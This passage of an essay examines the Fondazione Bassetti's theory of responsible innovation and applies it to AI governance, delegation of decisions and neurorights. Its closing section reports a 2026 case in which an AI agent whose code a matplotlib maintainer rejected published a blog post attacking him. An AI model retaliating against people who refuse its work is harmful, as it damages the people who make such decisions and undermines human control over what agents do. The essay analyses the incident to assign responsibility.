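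Voting also excludes some of the people a decision affects. Nobody in Hiroshima could vote for an American president, and people not yet born cannot vote at all. Bassetti also doubts that people who know nothing about a subject can decide on it. According to Hankins, his solution is that the population should choose who makes the decisions. This is close to ordinary representative government, and voters would still need some knowledge to choose good decision-makers. De Maio had warned at Alz that governments under pressure from public opinion skipped the analysis of technical questions, when democracy ought to mean analysing them more deeply.

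Democracy is a reasonable answer to who authorises an innovation. But it settles who is accountable for the effects only where voters can remove the person who made the decision, and they cannot do that when the person is, for example, the head of a linen company.

### Power in the wider field

Two definitions dominate the academic field of responsible innovation. Von Schomberg's, from 2011, describes a transparent process in which innovators and others in society "become mutually responsive to each other" as they consider whether an innovation and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) defines it as "taking care of the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation" (quoted in a review by the Bassetti Foundation, 2013), and its framework has four dimensions: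 anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. Both definitions make responsibility collective. Von Schomberg argues that modern innovations hardly ever have a single author, so an ethics of individual intentions no longer fits them. Bassetti's stress on power adds a distinction within the collective, since those who could have said no owe more than those who merely took part. But he lacks a standard for judging the result and a procedure for reaching it. Von Schomberg takes his standard from the goals in the Treaty on European Union because, he argues, Europeans have agreed to them democratically, and a research team can at least use the four dimensions to decide what to work on.

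Critics have since accused the field of neglecting power, and *On with critique!* (2024) collects several of their criticisms. Michiel van Oudheusden wrote in 2014 that supporters of responsible innovation said little about the politics inside their own deliberations, such as who chooses the participants. Frahm, Doezema and Pfotenhauer argued in 2022 that the European Commission had gained considerable power simply by defining responsible research and innovation, and that it valued public participation partly as a way to make Europe more competitive. The article's own example is a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report on military AI, which found the approach attractive partly because it might get around political obstacles. The *REALIGN Toolkit*, a recent open letter by social scientists, humanities scholars and technology developers, criticises projects for still involving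 the public late and selectively, and for letting unequal power shape the participation itself.

These criticisms support Bassetti's choice of starting point, but they also apply to his democratic answer. If a company chooses whom to consult, sets the agenda and can ignore the result, it keeps its surplus of power. Bassetti argues that the company has a duty to answer to the people it consults, but he gives them no way to enforce that duty.

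## The idea applied to new technologies and to AI

The foundation usually asks people who build or study a technology what responsibility would mean there, and seldom judges the technology itself. Between 2002 and 2005 it invited the American bioethicist Daniel Callahan, the French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour and the economist Richard Nelson to lecture on innovation and its social and political implications. According to the Fondazione Bassetti's *Sapere, fare, potere. Verso un’innovazione responsabile* (2007), a notice of the collected lectures, it wanted such guests to consider whether innovation and responsibility have to be a zero-sum game. Colombo had feared at Alz that they might be.

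The foundation then commissioned a set of interviews, *Conversations on Innovation, Power, and Responsibility*, in which Jeff Ubois asked thirteen people in fields from genetics to design what responsibility in innovation is. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was working on autonomous weapons, whose arrival he considered almost inevitable. A disturbing video from Iraq had prompted him to think about his own responsibility, and he set out to build the existing laws of war into the machines. He thought robots could behave better than soldiers, some of whom abused civilians or kept quiet about war crimes. Arkin takes responsibility for how the weapons will behave, but by treating them as almost inevitable he leaves out Bassetti's other question of who authorises them.

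Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, gave the most practical answer. His software had helped Las Vegas casinos find out who they were dealing with, and he later adapted it for national security. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids arbitrary arrest, and Jonas concluded that a system the police use to detain people must record who supplied each piece of data and when, because otherwise nobody can trace and correct a mistake.

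In his foreword to the interviews, Bassetti remarked that many of the interviewees talked about responsibility but meant different things by it. He also thought that innovators still did not see it in a wider historical and political framework. The foundation continued to explore the question, and in November 2016 it hosted David Guston of Arizona State University for a lecture on synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms with functions not found in nature. The lecture was titled "From Frankenstein to Synthetic Biology: Responsible Innovation and the Insufficiency of 'Cool'".

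### Who has power over AI

AI has since become one of the foundation's main subjects. Samorè set out his view on 14 November 2024 at a workshop that two philosophers from the University of Milan organised at the foundation. The title of his talk echoes the opening of the Stoic philosopher Epictetus's handbook, where Epictetus writes that some things are in our power and others are not.

Samorè says that individual entrepreneurs now invest as much as states do in AI and brain implants. He gives no figures for this, but in an earlier talk published by the Bassetti Foundation, he said that the market value of the big technology companies had grown by $4.23 trillion in 2023. Equal investment does not make a company as powerful as a state, which can also tax, forbid and confiscate. But Bassetti's second ingredient of innovation, the means to put new knowledge into effect, depends most on money.

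As an example of companies outmanoeuvring governments, Samorè cites Microsoft's hiring of the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and several of his developers in 2024. He says Microsoft hired them, instead of buying their company, to get round competition law. The British competition authority still reviewed the hiring as a merger and cleared it.

Samorè borrows his second point from the philosopher Paul Ricœur, who described an age with a bulimia of means and an atrophy of ends, in which people can do more and more but are increasingly unsure what for. Samorè says a struggle over purpose begins as soon as people can do more. Armies, for example, use AI to select bombing targets, while hospitals use it to improve people's health.

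He says regulators are always running behind, and he explains this with a play on words. Innovation is not *normale* (normal), so it is hard to *normare* (make rules for). This follows from the foundation's definition, because lawmakers write rules for cases they can imagine. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared the next year, and legislators had to add them.

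Samorè's last point is about legitimacy. He cites a long-running international survey that asks people whom they trust. Respondents used to name religious, political or scientific authorities, but at some point they began to answer "someone like me". He says societies have not yet decided whether AI belongs with decisions imposed from above by established powers or with those that come from below, from people like oneself.

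The miniskirt suggests a way to decide. Its buyers made it an innovation, and hundreds of millions of people have chosen to use chatbots too. But a woman who owned a miniskirt could keep wearing it whatever Mary Quant did next, whereas a company can change its chatbot for everyone overnight. By this test, a chatbot on a company's servers is power from above, however popular it is. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable computers can keep running it. This makes the model more like the miniskirt, but it also means nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

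Samorè's remedy is to bring informed members of the public into decisions through citizens' juries, consensus conferences and other methods. He says that these oblige people who would otherwise avoid the discussion to take part in it. However, a jury cannot oblige a company to take part unless a law or a funding condition requires the company to do so.

### A different kind of knowledge

In June 2025 the foundation published a white paper on AI that is part argument and part anthology. Its presentation of the document, *Per una responsabilità dell'intelligenza artificiale*, lists a preface by Piero Bassetti and eight chapters. The preface and the first chapter, on delegating decisions, use the foundation's own terms of knowledge, power and responsibility. The second chapter covers rights over the mind, on which the foundation had held several seminars. The third consists of nine interviews,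 so its opinions are the guests' own. The remaining chapters collect pieces on the cost of generative AI, ageing, health data, the metaverse and the arts. Samorè wrote one of the pieces on ageing, but most of the collected pieces are by other contributors.

Bassetti writes in the preface that the problem AI raises has more to do with different knowledge than with additional knowledge. This changes his own definition of innovation, whose first ingredient is knowing more than before. On power, he sees a need for new rules and rights, even if only as an ideal, and for new kinds of education and citizenship.

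He came closer to explaining the difference at an event in October 2025. According to the Bassetti Foundation, he said that AI works on knowledge quantitatively, while genius creates knowledge by seeing that previously unconnected facts can be connected. He added that if people accepted AI's kind of intelligence as the standard, Leonardo da Vinci would count as an idiot. He also said that innovation belongs to the sacred and not to power, and by "sacred" he meant a quality of being rather than religion. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that makes power half of innovation.

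The contrast with genius was already doubtful when he drew it. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needed. AI systems have since solved much harder open problems. These systems do search on an enormous scale, as Bassetti says, but their results are new knowledge.

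His argument about responsibility does not depend on the contrast, and may be stronger without it. With the atomic bomb, physicists had the knowledge and a president had the power, so neither could proceed without the other. If AI can produce discoveries, a company with enough money for computers can buy the knowledge and the power together, and fewer people are in a position to refuse.

### Delegation and abdication

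The white paper's central question is how people can delegate decisions to AI without abdicating, the presentation's term for giving up power altogether and responsibility with it. The presentation does not specify exactly where delegation becomes abdication, but a workable test is whether the person who handed over the decision can still check it, overrule it and take the task back.

Abbà's *Oltre la denuncia*, an article in the first chapter, discusses harm to poor people in the United States. Its evidence comes from TechTonic Justice, an American campaign group, which reported that AI had contributed to refusals of health insurance and of the home care that keeps people out of institutions. Kevin De Liban, the group's founder, had earlier fought such a case in Arkansas. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled people, and it cut the care of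 Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Nurses had previously used their own judgement to set the hours, but now they filled in answers and the algorithm calculated the number. By the test above, the state had abdicated, because the nurse could no longer correct an obvious mistake.

Putting a human back in charge does not automatically solve this. Michael Twidale, an information scientist Ubois interviewed, proposed software whose recommendations employees may override if they sign for it and can give their boss a very good reason. This makes employees accountable only for disagreeing, so cautious ones will tend to accept the recommendations. A fairer design would also require employees to explain why they agree, at least when a mistake could leave someone without care.

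Companies can delegate ethical problems as well as decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Journal of Responsible Innovation*, Hankins (2025) reviews an article by Christian Herzog and Sabrina Blank that criticises "ethics as a service", the idea that AI developers can hand ethical problems to outside specialists. Herzog and Blank want developers to treat these problems as part of their profession. Hankins also reviews Dafna Burema's account of working as an in-house AI ethicist, a job that made her a colleague of the people she was supposed to evaluate.

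In July 2026 Bassetti, then 98, extended the worry from decisions to judgement when he spoke in Monza to representatives of several religions. Monico (2026) published a reworked version of his remarks in *La sfida dell’intelligenza artificiale all’autorità umana*. Bassetti said that a father could once argue with his son about what the son had heard on television, because the message came from outside both of them. He said that AI takes part in forming the thought itself, before the argument begins.

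His main example was a priest who asks an AI system to write the Sunday sermon. The sermon might include ideas from Jewish, Islamic or political traditions. Bassetti thought these could even enrich it, but the priest would be preaching them without having recognised or considered them. Priests have long used books of other people's sermons, but they can find out about the outlook of a book's named author. They cannot see the training choices that shaped the values in an AI system's answer. By the earlier test, this is delegation as long as the priest can still read the draft critically and rewrite it. It becomes abdication when he no longer knows his subject well enough to notice what is in the text.

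### Rights over the mind and a voice in decisions

The white paper's second chapter covers neurorights, legal protections for the brain and mental life. Devices that record or stimulate the brain began in medicine and are now becoming consumer products. In the chapter, supporters of new rights want to protect mental privacy, mental integrity and cognitive liberty (the freedom to control one's own thinking). Gabriele Giacomini, a regular contributor to the foundation, calls the principle *habeas mentem*, after *habeas corpus*, the old rule that lets prisoners have a court examine whether their detention is lawful. According to the Bassetti Foundation, he developed the principle in a 2026 article that opens a special issue of the journal *Neuroethics*.

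Chile had already tried something similar. It amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its supreme court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. A legal right is more concrete than most of what the foundation recommends, because it lets one person enforce another's responsibility. It is also subject to the limits of Bassetti's third premise. Legislators could protect brain data because they could imagine a company misusing it, but such a right does little about effects that nobody has thought of.

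The first chapter also proposes AI as an aid to participatory democracy, and there is some evidence that it can help. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team reported in *Science* that people in Britain discussing divisive political questions preferred an AI mediator's group statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But agreement on a statement is worth less if somebody has steered the discussion. Christine Peterson, a campaigner on nanotechnology policy, had told Ubois that "you can get 'the public' to say anything", depending on who is chosen and what the organisers tell them. Whoever configures an AI mediator gains some of that influence over every group that uses it.

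The foundation has continued this public work in 2026. It reports a series of meetings with N.i.n.a. Watch, a Milan group that studies AI's effects. The meetings are about AI, bias, culture and rights, and include one in a library in the Baggio district.

### What the guests made of the argument

In the first of its dialogues on responsibility and AI, the Fondazione Bassetti interviewed Guido Boella, a computer scientist at the University of Turin who co-founded the Italian Society for the Ethics of AI. Boella says AI "changes the pivot of ethics". He thinks AI is too new for fixed rules, so people have to start from principles and let the ethics develop with the technology.

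Boella finds the atomic bomb, Bassetti's favourite example, a poor guide because AI is far more pervasive. Printing is a better one, and Samorè speaks of living in a "second Gutenberg". But many artisans could afford to print, Boella says, whereas AI is moving away even from publicly funded research. The comparison with medical ethics also fails, because a doctor faces a patient and knows what the decision is, while many of the millions of programmers working on AI see only a small piece of it.

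This last point is awkward for Bassetti, whose argument works best when a few people could have said no. The programmers cannot each carry the whole responsibility, but their managers can still cancel a product. Boella looks to politics. He thinks it dangerous to let the big companies write the rules on the grounds that they know more, and he criticises Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for proposing state licences for AI. He says these would shut out open-source developers with far fewer resources, even though they sound reasonable.

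A licence is one of the few ways to make a developer answer for effects before they occur, as forward-looking responsibility requires. If only rich companies can afford one, though, it also strengthens those that already have the most power. A state could reduce this conflict by requiring licences only for the most capable systems, but it would then have to decide which systems those are, with advice from the companies that built them.

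Davide Picca, who works on AI and the humanities at Lausanne, and the philosopher Alberto Romele spoke to the foundation in 2025, interviewed by Riccardo Fedriga, a historian of ideas who advises it. Picca wants responsibility to become a practice that developers, institutions and citizens share. He wants citizens to help set the aims and limits of innovation, rather than only be consulted. That goes further than a citizens' jury whose advice a government may ignore. He does not discuss the risk that a company could use shared responsibility to blame everyone else. To avoid this, each party's share of responsibility would have to match what it could have changed.

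Romele says that a few companies already dominate AI, whereas public institutions long planned and governed railways, energy and space. The contrast holds for space but much less for railways, since private companies built most of the British and American networks. The US federal government began regulating railway prices only in 1887, more than half a century after the first lines opened. So private companies have controlled a vital technology before, and it took the public decades to gain any control over it.

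Romele's most original suggestion is to build "agonistic" machines that offer divergent views of the world and provoke disagreement. He thinks current AI systems are too agreeable, and that too much agreement is itself a danger. He takes the idea of agonism, in which people treat opponents as legitimate adversaries and not as enemies to destroy, from the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe.

In his Monza talk, by contrast, Bassetti expects churches, parties and businesses each to want an AI system with their own values. He thinks this would be the worst thing the technology could do for values, because it would give each system of belief a powerful means of persuasion. He and Romele may agree more than it seems, because both want people to keep arguing, and a machine that challenges its user is very different from one that a party has built to confirm what its members think. But the distinction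 depends on who selects the opposing views, and a company could easily appear to offer disagreement while leaving out the positions it dislikes.

### A test case from 2026

An incident in February 2026 shows how far these ideas help with an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps without continuous supervision. The analysis is independent of the foundation.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing graphs in Python. He rejected code from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun because the project required a human to take charge of such contributions. The agent looked up his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of guarding his territory. Shambaugh told the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The person running the agent later came forward anonymously, described it as a social experiment,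 and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that lets language models act on a user's behalf. AI companies knew how to build the models, and Steinberger knew how to turn a model into an agent. The operator needed neither skill, and needed very little money. According to the operator, the agent switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it was doing. Different people therefore had the knowledge and the power to act, Bassetti's two surpluses, and the power now took so little money that it was hardly a surplus.

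Responsibility is clearer when we ask who could have stopped the agent. The operator could have switched it off at any time, or required approval before it published anything about a named person. Each of the model companies could have refused the requests it received, but saw only part of what the agent was doing. Steinberger could have chosen more cautious settings before releasing the software, but could not recall the copies afterwards. The operator therefore bears the largest share of responsibility. By the test used earlier, this was delegation rather than abdication, because the operator could still check the agent's work, overrule it and take the task back. But by the operator's own account, they did not read the post before it was published, so their power to intervene did not protect Shambaugh.

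At the foundation's 2024 workshop, the legal scholar Federico Faroldi argued that even if an AI agent has intentions, they are not enough to make it responsible. In the Fondazione Bassetti's *Intenzione e responsabilità negli agenti di intelligenza artificiale*, he compares such agents with simple animals, many of which behave purposefully without anyone holding them morally or legally responsible.

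The case departs most from Bassetti's argument on the question of consent. The argument's first premise is that nobody asks people before an innovation changes their lives, but Matplotlib's maintainers had in effect been able to refuse. Their rule barred unsupervised agents, and Shambaugh applied it. The attack was a response to that refusal, so being able to refuse was of limited use to him without protection against retaliation.

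Bassetti's democratic answer gave Shambaugh no immediate remedy either, since voters cannot remove an anonymous operator. His account also does not settle how much responsibility Steinberger and the model companies bear. They understood the technology better than the operator did, but had less control over this agent. Bassetti defines innovation as the meeting of knowledge and power, and does not say which should count for more when different people hold them.
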